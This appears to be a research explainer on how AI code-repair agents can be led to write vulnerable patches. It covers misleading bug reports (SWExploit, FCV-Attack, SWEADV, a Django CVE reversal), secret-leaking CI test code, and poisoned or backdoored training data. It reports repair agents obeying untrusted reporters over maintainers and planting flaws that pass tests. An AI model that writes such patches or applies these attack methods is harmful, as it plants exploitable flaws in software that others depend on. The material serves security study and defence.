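# Can a compromised AI code-repair tool introduce vulnerabilities? Attack routes, evidence and defences

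## What does an automated repair tool do, and what does it have to trust?

Automated program repair (APR) is the field of software engineering that builds programs to fix faults in other programs. Most current APR tools are repair agents, which take a bug report and a code repository and produce a patch, a proposed set of changes to the source code. A large language model reads the report and code and writes the patch. The agent can also run commands to build the project, run the tests and read the results.

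An agent of this kind writes code that other people will run, and it works largely from material that its owner did not write. Strangers file bug reports, and the model learned from other people's code. The model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves, usually come from another company, as does the software wrapped around the model. An attacker who controls any of these might be able to get a vulnerability into a product through a tool that the product's own developers chose to install.

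### One bug, from report to merge

Astropy, a Python library for astronomers, once had a bug in the code that works out whether a combined mathematical model splits into independent parts. The code gave wrong answers for models nested inside other models. The bug is now an exercise in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real faults from open-source Python projects, and *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities* (Trad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses it as its opening example. An honest report of the bug would pass through roughly the stages of a typical repair pipeline described in *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk* (Przymus, Happe and Cito, 2026).

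A repair starts when a user opens an issue, which is a bug report or request filed with the project. On a public project, anyone with an account can open one. Requiring an account is a weak barrier because, as Przymus and colleagues point out, there are marketplaces for fake developer identities.

The project may then screen the report. One filter looks for dangerous text, in particular prompt injection, which is text in a model's input that the model treats as instructions against its operator's wishes. Another checks whether the report describes something an agent could repair. Either filter can be a model judge, a language model that decides whether an issue or a patch is malicious. Adversarial issues are hard to filter because they are written to look legitimate while steering the agent towards a harmful patch. Such an issue can read like an ordinary maintenance request and contain nothing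 that resembles a command to a machine.

The agent then tries to reproduce the fault. It builds Astropy, often inside a container, and runs code that produces the wrong answer. The container serves as a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and secrets a running program can reach. A stranger's text has therefore led a computer to run code before there is a patch for anyone to review.

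Once it has reproduced the fault, the agent edits the files and the patch goes to continuous integration (CI), the automated system that builds a project and runs its tests whenever code changes. For each bug, SWE-bench identifies the tests that failed before the repair and must now pass, as well as those that already passed and must still pass. If the build and tests succeed, the agent opens a pull request, which submits the patch to the project for review and merging.

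The patch may then go through more checks. Static analysis, often done with GitHub's CodeQL, looks for known dangerous patterns in the code without running it, and a second language model may comment on the change. The project may also have a review gate, a rule that nobody can merge the patch until a named check passes or a named person approves it. Some systems also keep provenance, a verifiable record of where software came from and which people, tools and steps produced it. According to the *Application card* for GitHub's Copilot agents, the cloud agent signs its commits, lists the person who started the task as co-author and links every commit to a log of the session.

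### What the tools of late 2026 may do without a person

By default, the main commercial products leave the decision to merge to a human. But during 2026, GitHub in particular added settings that let a project's owners remove human involvement from earlier steps and, more recently, from approval.

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent is the product closest to the pipeline above. It picks up a task from an issue, works in a temporary environment behind a firewall, and can push to only one branch, never directly to the project's main branch. It responds only to users with write access to the repository. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* explains that someone other than the person who requested the work must give the required approval.

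Only users with write access can start the agent, but it can still read text written by people without that access, such as when a maintainer assigns it a stranger's issue. GitHub filters out hidden characters that could conceal instructions in issues and comments, but visible instructions still reach the model. The agent can also take context from outside applications such as Slack and Jira.

Several options loosen these defaults. In March 2026, GitHub began letting administrators run CI on the agent's changes without a person's approval, which GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) presents as trading some safety for faster feedback. In June, GitHub added automations, which can start the agent whenever an issue opens, according to its *Schedule and automate tasks with Copilot cloud agent* (2026). Automations ignore events from users without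 write access unless an owner opts in, and according to GitHub's *About Copilot automations*, they are available only in private and internal repositories, so an outsider cannot trigger one through a public project. Since 1 September, Copilot's code reviewer has been able to give an approval that counts towards the number a repository requires. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes this as a preview feature that is off by default and that administrators can limit to chosen file paths.

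A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended automatic Copilot review to pull requests written by bots, including its own agent. The September announcement mentions no exception for those pull requests. In a private repository with every option switched on, an issue might therefore lead to an approved patch before any person has read the code.

GitHub also hosts agents from other companies, including Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Since June, it has run the same security checks on their code as on its own agent's, according to GitHub's *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026). It analyses the code with CodeQL, searches for leaked secrets, and compares new dependencies with a database of known vulnerabilities. Copilot Autofix, an older GitHub feature, suggests fixes for alerts from the code scanner. Users can now also assign security alerts to the cloud agent, according to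 GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*.

The security products from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic usually begin by scanning the code themselves, so the process does not start with a stranger's bug report. That code may still contain text from outsiders.

Google's CodeMender has been open to customers in preview since 21 July 2026. It looks for a flaw, builds a working exploit to confirm it, and writes and tests a fix. A model judge then checks that the fix does not disrupt what the program already does, which is a different task from looking for a deliberately planted flaw. Gerstenhaber and Viernickel (2026) write in *Now in preview* that developers approve each patch before it enters the repository. The reasoning happens on Google's servers, while a client on the customer's machine runs the commands. Google Cloud's *CodeMender overview* lists the local sandbox for those commands as optional.

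OpenAI's *Codex Security* describes a research preview that proposes patches but does not change code itself; a user can turn a proposal into a pull request. OpenAI gives agents more autonomy internally. Its *The defender’s window is closing* describes an internal repair drive across more than 100 service areas, in which Codex generated all the patches. Staff began with small batches and human review, then dropped repeated manual steps as results improved, though people still review consequential changes. OpenAI rolled back 0.53% of the fixes. This low rate is some evidence that the patches rarely broke things, but it is little evidence about planted flaws, because a security flaw that nobody noticed would not prompt a rollback.

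Anthropic's product is in public beta for enterprise customers. It scans with the company's Claude Mythos model and recommends a patch for each finding. Anthropic's *Claude Security* states that every patch requires human review and approval.

Patches from these systems already reach software that many others depend on. OpenAI reports that its open-source security work has covered 41 projects and produced 263 patches, of which maintainers have accepted 143.

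### When an attack counts as a success

Trad and colleagues write the pipeline as a function. Let R be the repository, i the issue and V the repair agent. The agent's patch is then

p = V(R, i)

Let T be the automated validation, in practice the test suite. T(R, p) = 1 when the patch applies cleanly and all the required tests pass; otherwise T(R, p) = 0. The attacker submits an altered issue i\*, and the agent returns p\* = V(R, i\*). The attack succeeds when

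p\* contains the intended flaw, and T(R, p\*) = 1

A patch that also fixes the reported bug while meeting both conditions is what researchers call functionally correct but vulnerable.

The attacker in this threat model can read whatever the project has made public and can write or influence an issue. They cannot edit the repository, the tests or the patch. They do not know which agent the project uses and have no access to its model or its test infrastructure.

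A patch "contains the intended flaw" only if it connects the dangerous code to the code path under repair. A dangerous function that nothing calls does not count. Trad and colleagues check this by inspecting the patch, then run the patched program in a container to confirm that they can activate the flaw.

Over N attempts, the fix rate is the share of patches that pass the tests, the injection success rate is the share that contain the working flaw, and the attack success rate is the share that do both. The attack success rate can't be higher than either of the other two rates, or lower than their sum minus one. For example, if 80 of 100 patches pass the tests and 60 contain the flaw, then between 40 and 60 attacks succeeded, but the exact number can't be calculated from those two rates alone.

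Przymus and colleagues instead count an attack as successful if two human experts judge that the patch achieves what the attacker wanted, even if it fails the test suite. Some of their attacks aim only to waste reviewers' time. The two papers' success rates therefore can't be compared directly. Neither definition requires anyone to merge the patch, so both measure how often an attack gets as far as review.

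Passing the tests is weak evidence that a patch is safe. A test suite runs the program on a finite list of inputs and compares each result with an expected one. Suppose an honest patch p passes every test, and a harmful patch p\* behaves identically on the listed inputs but differently on another input. Then T(R, p) = T(R, p\*) = 1, however serious the difference is. An attacker can choose a flaw that affects only untested inputs, while an accidental bug has some chance of affecting a tested one.

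In one of Trad and colleagues' examples, the added code acts on a value in the program's environment that only an attacker would set. An ordinary test run never sets it, so nothing unusual happens. Developers write tests for the features they want and the bugs they have already met. They rarely check for unrelated behaviour, such as whether a function for combining astronomical models also runs system commands.

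The same gap exists for flaws that a project has already fixed. A patch that undoes the fix for an old CVE (a catalogued vulnerability in a particular product) will pass unless somebody wrote a test for that fix, and Przymus and colleagues observe that test coverage is rarely complete, especially for security fixes. They also point out that in an ordinary repository the tests sit next to the code, so a patch can change them. Trad and colleagues assume in their model that a patch cannot do this.

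### Four places to get in

The notation p = V(R, i) shows the issue i as an input, but it doesn't show how V was made. A model developer trained V on data and stored the result as a file of weights, which somebody then packaged with other software. An attacker can change i by writing an issue, or change V by tampering with the data, the weights or the packaging. Once V has been changed, even an honest issue can produce a flawed patch.

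Data poisoning means placing chosen examples in training data so that the trained model misbehaves in a chosen way. Attackers can do this because model developers collect code that other people wrote. GitHub acknowledges that Copilot's training data comes from existing repositories and may carry their errors. Poisoning can train a backdoor into a model, which is hidden behaviour that appears when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Someone with access to the model's weights can install a backdoor more directly.

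The tool's own software includes its plugins. Many agents connect to MCP servers, which are programs that give them extra tools and data through a shared protocol. GitHub warns developers that a malicious MCP server could introduce harmful behaviour.

| Entry point | What the attacker must control | How far one success could reach | Which later check could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue text | An account that can file an issue, or influence over someone who files one | One project and everyone who installs its software | Screening of the issue; scanning and review of the patch |
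| Training data | Some of the code or text that a model developer collects | Every project that uses a model trained on it, if the effect survives training | Scanning and review of the patch; the issue may be entirely innocent |
| Model weights | The training process, the file, or the place where users download it | Every project that runs that copy of the model | Comparison with the publisher's original, if someone swapped the file; otherwise scanning and review of the patch |
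| The tool's release or plugins | The publisher's account or build system, or a plugin that users connect | Every installation that takes the update or connects the plugin | Provenance records for the release; sandbox limits and logs; patch review, for whatever ends up in the patch |

The third column gives an attack's possible reach, not its expected reach. A successful attack through issue text has the smallest reach, but issue text is by far the easiest to control. Przymus and colleagues argue that malicious bug reports are cheap to mass-produce and attract less scrutiny than a pull request from an unknown contributor, so one attacker can try many projects at once. If an attack on a popular library succeeds, the library's next release will also carry the flaw to programs whose developers have never heard of the repair agent.

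### Planted flaws and harm during the run

The planted flaws discussed so far end up in the source code. They do no damage until the project merges the patch, ships the result and somebody exploits them. That delay gives reviewers time to catch them.

An attacker can also do harm while the agent or the CI system is still working. The machines they run on often hold access tokens, passwords and permissions, and they run code that nobody has approved yet. Przymus and colleagues list the CI environment as a separate asset to protect, alongside the source code and the project's computing power and reviewers' time. In one of their attack types, the agent writes a patch whose test code leaks secrets as soon as CI runs it. The offending lines are visible in the patch, but the secrets may already have leaked by the time a reviewer opens the pull request, and rejecting the patch does not undo the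 leak.

The formal success condition does not cover this kind of harm, because a theft can succeed even when T(R, p) = 0 or the agent never produces a patch.

Protection against run-time harm must therefore come earlier in the pipeline. By default, GitHub makes CI workflows wait for a person's approval because they may have access to tokens and secrets. The setting it added in March removes that wait. The cloud agent receives only the secrets that someone has placed in its own environment, and its firewall blocks connections to unauthorised hosts.

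One kind of harm can also lead to the other. If the stolen secret is the token a project uses to publish releases, the thief can publish a tampered version directly, without opening a pull request for anyone to review.

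## Can a misleading bug report make a repair tool write a vulnerability?

Four research teams have used misleading bug reports to try to make repair agents write vulnerabilities, and each got insecure patches from every agent it tested. Their headline success rates range from under 20% to over 90%, partly because the attacks and models differed and partly because the teams counted different outcomes as successes. Agents also write insecure patches when nobody is attacking them, so the attack figures mean little unless we know how often that happens.

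### How often patches are flawed when nobody attacks

In *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?*, Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) examined the patches that four agents wrote for the 2,294 issues in SWE-bench's test set. They scanned every changed file with three static analysis tools before and after the patch, and counted only new flaws in files that at least two of the tools flagged. A researcher then read the code and discarded false alarms.

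The agents rarely added confirmed flaws. Of the two open-source agents OpenHands and SWE-agent, OpenHands, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, added one or more on 11 of the 2,294 issues, and SWE-agent, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did so on 4. AutoCodeRover did so on 3 and HoneyComb on 2. The human developers who originally fixed these bugs also added a flaw on 2. The worst agent's rate was about 0.5%, and the other agents' counts are too small to distinguish them from the human developers. OpenHands looks worse if one counts individual flaws, because it added 44, but 35 of those came from three issues. Its patch for one of those issues was more than 500,000 lines long.

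The same team tested models without an agent, giving each one the files it needed to change. Across about 21,000 issues, Llama 3.3 added 135 confirmed flaws, compared with 12 from the developers. One unintentional flaw came from an issue that asked for better password hashing in a project that already had a strong method in need of an upgrade. Instead of upgrading it, the model wrote a new method using a fast function that makes stolen passwords easier to guess. Most of Llama's flaws appeared in patches for bug reports that lacked code examples, a description of the expected behaviour or steps to reproduce the fault.

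A second estimate is higher. In *When "Correct" Is Not Safe*, Peng, Song and colleagues (2026) took only patches that fixed the bug and passed every test, and had a language model check them for four flaw types from the CWE, the standard catalogue of software weaknesses. It flagged between 0.0% and 6.0% of the patches across 12 agent-model pairings. The rates were highest, at 4.3% to 6.0%, with mini-SWE-agent, a stripped-down relative of SWE-agent.

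These two estimates err in opposite directions. Sajadi and colleagues discarded any flaw that only one scanner detected, so their count is closer to a lower bound. Peng and colleagues had no comparable filter for false positives from their model judge. For ordinary bugs like those in SWE-bench, a background rate between 0.1% and 6% fits both estimates.

Other kinds of work produce much higher rates. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, gave security-related tasks to seven agent frameworks, all running on the older and smaller GPT-4o-mini. Of 1,030 runs, 170 passed the functional checks but left the code insecure. In most of these, the agent had omitted a protection or left the work incomplete. In 30.6% of the 170, or about 5% of all runs, it introduced a new flaw. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, a 2025 benchmark of real-world tasks, found vulnerabilities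 in more than 70% of the working code that agents wrote.

A coding agent can also imitate insecure code around the change it is making. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) tested five frontier coding agents in real C and C++ repositories, with no attacker involved. It compared how often they produced working, secure code when the existing code was secure and when it wasn't. The gap ranged from 25% to 49%, and asking the agents to follow the repository's conventions widened it to between 39% and 55%.

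Evidence from everyday use is consistent with this, though it isn't specific to repair. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real developers' sessions with coding agents, found that commits written almost entirely by an agent introduced scanner-detected flaws at about 3.8 times the rate of commits written by people alone. Developers may give agents different work from what they do themselves, which could explain part of the difference.

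All four attack studies use SWE-bench bugs or projects, so the low background rates are the right comparison. An accidental flaw is also less useful to an attacker than a planted one, because the attacker didn't choose where it went and still has to find it.

### Fifty-one false reports and one undone security fix

Przymus and colleagues used Devstral, a small open-weight model, to write 51 adversarial issues for private copies of five well-known Python projects. Devstral runs on a consumer graphics card, so an attacker using it doesn't have to get past a provider's safety filters. The researchers sent the issues to SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4. When they began in May 2025, SWE-agent was at the top of the leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified, a curated subset of the SWE-bench benchmark.

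SWE-agent produced a patch for all 51 issues, and two security experts judged that 46 of the patches (90%) did what the attacker wanted.

| Type of issue | What the attacker wants | Issues | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated task | The agent adds something pointless | 5 | 5 |
| Noise | The agent and its reviewers waste effort on a non-problem | 8 | 8 |
| CI attack | Test code that leaks secrets or runs remote commands | 10 | 10 |
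| Injection | Insecure logic in the product's code | 14 | 10 |
| CVE reversal | Removal of an earlier security fix | 14 | 13 |

The paper's text in one place gives eight unrelated-task issues, but the results table has five, and only five brings the total to 51.

The 90% figure includes 46 successes, but 13 of them only wasted the project's time and added no vulnerability. Of the 38 attempts at something harmful, 33 succeeded, or 87%. Ten of those 33 targeted the CI system while it ran. Of the 28 attempts to plant flaws in the product itself, 23 succeeded, or 82%.

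One of the reversals concerned Django, a widely used framework for building websites. Its developers had fixed CVE-2025-32873, a flaw that could make the function for stripping HTML tags very slow on inputs with long runs of unclosed tags. The fix added a check that rejects such inputs. The adversarial issue was a request to remove the check on the grounds that it also rejected legitimate pages. Its text included the CVE number and described the check as a security measure, but SWE-agent removed the check anyway, which brought the vulnerability back.

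Real maintainers receive complaints like this one, because security fixes sometimes break things. An experienced developer and a security specialist read all the issues and found them plausible at first glance, but on a closer look they could tell that most were malicious. The CI and injection issues contained requests that should alarm anyone who thinks about security, while the CVE reversals and the noise were harder to spot. Reversing a CVE fix also gives the attacker a flaw whose workings are already public.

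The experiment is small, with one agent and one model. The researchers developed their attack patterns on Django before running them on all five projects, so the Django results may overstate how well the method works. They also didn't give the agent a matching set of honest issues for comparison. This hardly matters for the reversals, since an agent is very unlikely to undo a particular security fix by chance.

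### Attacks that also fix the bug

The issues in that study described problems that didn't exist. In the other three studies, the issues described real bugs, and an attack counted as a full success only if the agent fixed the bug. The patch from a fully successful attack is functionally correct but vulnerable, so the maintainers get the fix they wanted and have less reason to examine it further.

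Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *When Correct Patches Become Vulnerable*, built SWExploit, a system that adds false technical details to a genuine issue so that dangerous code looks like part of the repair. The system then uses a summary of the target agent's patch to revise the issue, for up to ten rounds. The researchers used SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 self-contained bugs, and tested 12 pairings drawn from three agents and five models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main experiment, the dangerous code contained a flaw that lets an attacker run system commands.

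Between 71% and 91% of the patches that fixed the bug also contained the flaw in code that the rest of the program called. The 91% figure is the most widely quoted, but it comes from one of the weakest repairers, Mini-SWE-agent with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which fixed only 11% of the bugs, or about 33 of the 300. About 30 of those patches contained the flaw, which is 10% of all attempts. SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 is more worrying because it fixed 45% of the bugs and 87% of those fixes contained the flaw, so about 39% of its attempts both fixed the bug and introduced the flaw.

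Attackers can't always exploit a flaw that a scanner detects. Chen and colleagues ran the patched programs on handmade inputs to try to trigger the flaw, and the rates dropped. With SWE-agent and Claude Sonnet 4, 45% of correct patches had a demonstrably exploitable flaw. With mini-SWE-agent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the share fell from the scanner-based 80% to 10%. These figures are lower bounds because the researchers tried only a limited set of inputs, but the drop is large enough to suggest that the scanner-based rates overstate how often the flaws are exploitable.

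Peng and colleagues' method, FCV-Attack, gives the attacker a single attempt. It adds a suggestion in the style of a helpful developer to a real issue and submits it without revision. They tested 12 pairings of agent and model, each only on bugs it had already fixed from the unaltered report. Counting any of their four flaw types, the attack succeeded in 18.1% to 62.9% of cases, depending on the pairing.

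This is the only one of the four studies that reports how often the same types of flaw appear with and without the attack. With the attack, that rate rose from 3.2% to 62.9% for SWE-agent with GPT-5 mini, and from 3.7% to 55.6% for OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4. A judge that reports too many flaws would be unlikely to produce such a large difference, unless the attack text also made it more likely to report flaws.

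Nearly all of the effect comes from flaws that expose sensitive information, for example by writing passwords to a log file. Attacks aimed at this kind of flaw succeeded in 15.0% to 56.3% of cases. SQL injection, in which a user's input can alter a database query, never exceeded 2.8%. Code injection peaked at 13.8%. Cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run code in another user's browser, reached 27.4% in one pairing and stayed at or below 11.1% in the rest. With Claude Sonnet 4, information exposure succeeded more than half the time on all three agents, and no other type of flaw exceeded 2.8%. Peng and colleagues suggest that extra logging looks like ordinary, helpful work, and that training has taught the models to avoid constructs known to be dangerous.

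Easy bugs were riskier than hard ones. The share of vulnerable patches generally fell as the number of repair steps rose, although the researchers had expected longer repairs to offer more chances for an unsafe edit. They also replayed an agent's steps from a run without the attack, placed the malicious suggestion at the start and let the model write only the final patch. With Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, attempts to introduce an information exposure flaw still succeeded 47.5% of the time, against 54.2% when the agent ran freely. Someone watching the agent's intermediate steps could therefore see nothing suspicious and still receive a vulnerable patch.

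In the most recent of the four studies, from September 2026, Trad and colleagues built SWEADV, a benchmark of 750 adversarial issues, five for each of 150 bugs from SWE-bench Verified. The five are meant to cause command execution, unsafe loading of data, file writes to places the attacker picks, denial of service, and weak hashing of sensitive values. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote each issue and powered a stand-in repair agent. If the stand-in's patch lacked the intended flaw, the issue-writing model received feedback and tried again. Only issues that had worked on the stand-in entered the benchmark.

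mini-SWE-agent then attempted each finished issue once with each of three other models. The attack succeeded in 52.5% of cases with GPT-5-Mini, 54.0% with MiniMax-M2.5 and 48.5% with DeepSeek-R, averaging 51.7%. By attack type and model, success rates ranged from 40.0% for attacks on file locations with DeepSeek-R to 64.0% for weak hashing with MiniMax-M2.5. The file-location attacks may have succeeded least often because code that writes files is more likely to make a test fail.

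The flaw got into patches in 75.2% to 81.7% of cases, but the attack succeeded much less often because many of those patches failed the tests. If planting the flaw and fixing the bug were unrelated, multiplying their rates would give success rates of 51.9%, 54.8% and 48.9% for the three models, all within a percentage point of the measured rates. Adding the flaw therefore seems neither to help nor to hinder the repair. The adversarial issues also didn't cause a large rise in failed repairs. Two of the models fixed slightly fewer bugs from them than from the unaltered ones, and GPT-5-Mini fixed more, possibly because the altered issues contained more guidance on how to write the code.

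### The success rates on one scale

SWExploit's 91% is a share of the patches that fixed the bug, while SWEADV's 51.7% is a share of all attempts, so the two can't be compared directly. The table gives both rates for every study. Where a paper reports only one, the other is calculated from the paper's own numbers.

| Attack | Models behind the agent | Chance to rehearse | Flawed and passing, share of all attempts | Flawed, share of passing patches |
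|---|---|---|---|---|
| Przymus and colleagues, 38 harmful issues | Claude Sonnet 4 | Patterns developed on one project | 58–71% | 81–100% |
| Chen and colleagues, SWExploit | Claude 3.5, 3.7 and 4 Sonnet; Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro | Up to ten rounds against the target | 8–39% | 71–91% |
| Peng and colleagues, information exposure | Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 mini, Kimi K2, Qwen3-Coder | None | 15–56% | 22–71% |
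| Peng and colleagues, other three flaws | The same four | None | 0–27% | 0–47% |
| Trad and colleagues, SWEADV | GPT-5-Mini, MiniMax-M2.5, DeepSeek-R | Retries on a stand-in agent | 49–54% | 74–83% |
| Trad and colleagues, rerun of SWExploit | The same three | None against these models | 19–26% | 20–28% |

The top row is a range because Przymus and colleagues report how many patches failed the test suite and how many served the attacker, but not how many did both. Of the 38 patches, 11 failed. Between 22 and 27 served the attacker and also passed, meaning they stayed within the number of test failures the project tolerates.

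SWExploit and SWEADV have similar results when measured on the same scale. In both, when the target agents fixed the bug, the fix usually also contained a vulnerability. Their original figures differ because SWEADV's models fixed more bugs.

The studies in the table differ in what they count as a flaw. Przymus and colleagues relied on two experts. Chen and colleagues used a scanner and checked that other code called the flawed part, Peng and colleagues used a model as the judge, and Trad and colleagues checked for a specific pattern and then ran the program. Attacks designed for one of these set-ups do poorly in another. When Chen and colleagues adapted two other methods to their own experiment, the Przymus method planted a working flaw in at most 7% of patches and FCV-Attack in at most 8%. They explain that these methods tended to produce dangerous functions that nothing in the program called,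 which don't count as flaws under their definition. The comparison may understate both methods, because they were adapted and Chen and colleagues were also testing a method of their own.

When Trad and colleagues reran SWExploit on their three models, using 100 bugs, it succeeded in only 18.8% to 26.4% of attempts. Simin Chen and Baishakhi Ray worked on both papers, so the rerun didn't come from a rival group. The result can't show that newer models resist the attack, because the rerun didn't fully reproduce it. The published files included the adversarial issues for only one of the five attack types, so Trad and colleagues had to reconstruct the other four. The issues also hadn't been revised against the agent under attack. In the original study, leaving out that revision cut the share of patches carrying the flaw from 77% to 53% for mini-SWE-agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

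Peng and colleagues allow the attacker only one bug report, because ten near-identical reports on one public project would look strange. SWEADV's attacker needs no access to the target, because they rehearse on a private stand-in and the results carry over to other models. That makes SWEADV's success rate of about one in two the most useful single figure for judging the threat from a patient outsider to agents of this generation. However, the rate covers only issues that had already worked once. The paper doesn't report how many drafts failed, and all three models ran inside the same simple agent.

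### Stronger and newer models

Trad and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model than their other three. It both fixed the bug and introduced the flaw in 85.4% of cases. Based on this result, they suggest that better coding models may be easier to mislead because they follow instructions more closely.

The sample doesn't allow a fair comparison with the other three models, though, because the researchers saved money by giving Opus only the 206 issues that had already fooled all of them. These also seem to have been bugs that all three could fix. By simple arithmetic, the flaw must have got into all three models' patches for at least 249 of the 750 issues, so the smaller figure of 206 makes sense only if the patches also had to pass the tests. Selecting issues this way made a high success rate likely from the start, and the attack worked against Opus on 176 of the 206.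 Its success rate against Opus over the full benchmark would be 23% if Opus had resisted it on all 544 issues it never saw, and 96% if Opus had fallen for all of them. The result shows that a frontier model of late 2025 was vulnerable, but not whether it was more or less so than the cheaper ones.

Chen and colleagues' figures show the effect of capability more clearly, because they tested three generations of Claude in the same agents. With SWE-agent, the share of correct patches containing the flaw rose only slightly, from 82% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 87% with Claude Sonnet 4, while the share of bugs fixed under attack rose from 16% to 45%. The attacker's overall success rate, which is the product of the two, tripled from 13% to 39%. In these experiments, the stronger model was about as easy to mislead as the weaker one but much better at producing a patch that somebody would merge.

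Peng and colleagues likewise found the highest average success rates with the two proprietary models they tested, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 mini, and attributed this to instruction-following. Their results for each type of flaw complicate that explanation, because a model that simply followed instructions would also have accepted the code injection requests, and Claude Sonnet 4 almost never accepted them.

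None of the four studies includes a model from the second half of 2026. The closest test on current models is *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (November 2026). It took 43 real attacks on AI agents, which people had posted on GitHub, and replayed them against five models with simulated tools. Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra never carried out the attacker's instruction. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, complied with eight, one of them only in part. Seven of those eight attacks targeted agents that sort incoming issues, and projects tend to pick small, fast models for that job.

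This result is encouraging, but it concerns a different attack. Those 43 texts contain instructions to an AI, often to hand over secrets or apply a false label, and developers have spent years training models to ignore such instructions. An adversarial issue of the SWEADV kind contains a request for a code change, which is a repair agent's normal task. Each model was also run only once per attack, and some of the clean record comes from runs that returned no answer, which happened in 22 of the 43 runs for Opus 5.5 and 16 for Sonnet 5.5.

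*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, also from late 2026, is less reassuring. The frontier agents in the study copied flaws from the surrounding code, then often recognised those flaws when asked to review the result. They evidently had the security knowledge but didn't apply it while writing. Warning them against copying bugs, or reminding them about security in general, narrowed the gap between secure and insecure surroundings to between 11% and 32%. If existing code can override what a model knows about security, a well-written bug report might too, but nobody seems to have tested this on these models.

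### Is the agent compromised or just obedient?

One could object that none of this is an attack on the tool, because the agent made the change requested in the issue and nobody tampered with the model. A junior programmer given the same ticket might well have written the same code.

The agent itself is not compromised in any of the four studies, and it would handle a later, honest bug report normally. Legitimate reporters often propose a particular way to fix a bug, so an agent that ignored all such proposals would be much less useful. Even a request to roll back a security fix can be made in good faith.

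But the agent works for the project's maintainers, who may not know the person who filed the issue. Filing a report on a public project gives that person no authority over the code. A careful maintainer who reads that a security check is breaking legitimate pages will investigate the claim, and may then loosen the check or reject the complaint. SWE-agent treated the Django complaint as a decision that somebody had already made. It is fair to call this obedience, but the agent obeyed the reporter rather than the maintainers.

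The objection also overstates how candid some of the issues were. SWEADV's issues ask for a helper or a configuration feature as routine maintenance and don't mention what it would let an attacker do. SWExploit's issues contain invented technical evidence, and an agent that acts on that evidence has been deceived even if it does what the text asks.

The agents also obey inconsistently. In the FCV-Attack results, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted requests that exposed sensitive information but refused nearly all requests for code injection, though both were written in the same friendly style. So the model does exercise some judgement, rejecting requests that resemble textbook vulnerabilities but accepting those that resemble routine maintenance. Adding a line about keeping code secure and private to the agent's standing instructions helped only a little. For Kimi K2, it reduced the success rate for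 information exposure from 54.2% to 43.3%.

In an earlier version of the same paper, Peng, Song and colleagues (2025) point out that a well-meaning developer might copy bad advice from a tutorial or a forum into an issue. The agent would receive the same text as it would from an attacker, and the project would end up with the same flaw. The question in either case is whether the project's maintainers would have wanted the change if they had understood its effect.

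The objection does have force when applied to the remedy. Training a model to ignore hidden commands won't do much about a visible, reasonable-looking request. Somebody has to decide which of the changes a reporter asks for need a maintainer's consent. Przymus and colleagues propose that projects write such rules down for their agents, for instance that an agent must never revert a security fix or modify authentication code. They didn't test whether an agent would follow the rules when a reporter argued persuasively for an exception.

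## Can poisoned training data teach a model to write vulnerable code?

Restricting what bug reporters may ask for protects a project only if the model writes secure code when a report is honest. Poisoned training data can make the model write vulnerable code even then. The attacker may have poisoned the data years before anyone files the report, and never needs to contact the project.

Since 2020, researchers have used poisoned training data to make small code models write chosen vulnerabilities. Most experiments test models that complete a programmer's code or write a few lines from a description. There is much less evidence on repair, and the main experiment used an output that no maintainer would mistake for a fix.

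### From a public repository to a model's habits

Companies train code models on more code than their staff could read, so they pick repositories by rough signals such as popularity. Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) noted in *You Autocomplete Me* that 600 stars, GitHub's version of a "like", were enough to put a repository among the 5,000 most popular in Python. They also found services that claimed to sell stars.

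Training usually has two stages. In pretraining, the model is trained on a huge general collection of text and code. In fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on a smaller set chosen for a particular job. Poisoned examples can enter at either stage, but the same number makes up a much larger share of a fine-tuning set.

A language model writes code one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Training adjusts the model's weights to minimise a quantity called the loss:

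L = −(1/N) Σ log P(yₙ | xₙ)

Here xₙ is the context or request in the nth of N training examples, yₙ is the code that followed it, and P is the probability the model gives to that code. The loss falls as the model assigns more probability to the code in the examples, whether or not that code is secure.

Suppose one particular context c, such as the point where a programmer chooses an encryption method, appears in m poisoned examples with insecure code b and in h honest examples with secure code. A model that fitted those examples perfectly and learned nothing from similar contexts would write the insecure code with probability

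P(b | c) = m / (m + h)

This is only a rough guide, because real models generalise between contexts. But it explains why a small amount of poison can matter in a very large dataset. In the formula, the poison's effect depends on how many clean examples share its context, not on the total number of examples.

### With and without a trigger

An attacker who uses a trigger pairs the insecure code with a feature that hardly ever appears in honest data. h is then close to zero, so the formula gives a probability close to one. Ordinary testing is unlikely to expose the backdoor, because the test inputs will rarely contain that feature. But the trigger has to appear in the model's input, which for a repair agent would mean the issue or the repository. The attacker may therefore need to influence that input as well as the training data.

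Untriggered poisoning adds training examples that pair ordinary requests with insecure code. Anyone who later asks the model for that kind of code may receive the flaw, and the attacker needs no further access. However, unpoisoned examples of the same task counteract the poisoned ones, and anyone who tests the model on common security problems may notice the flaw.

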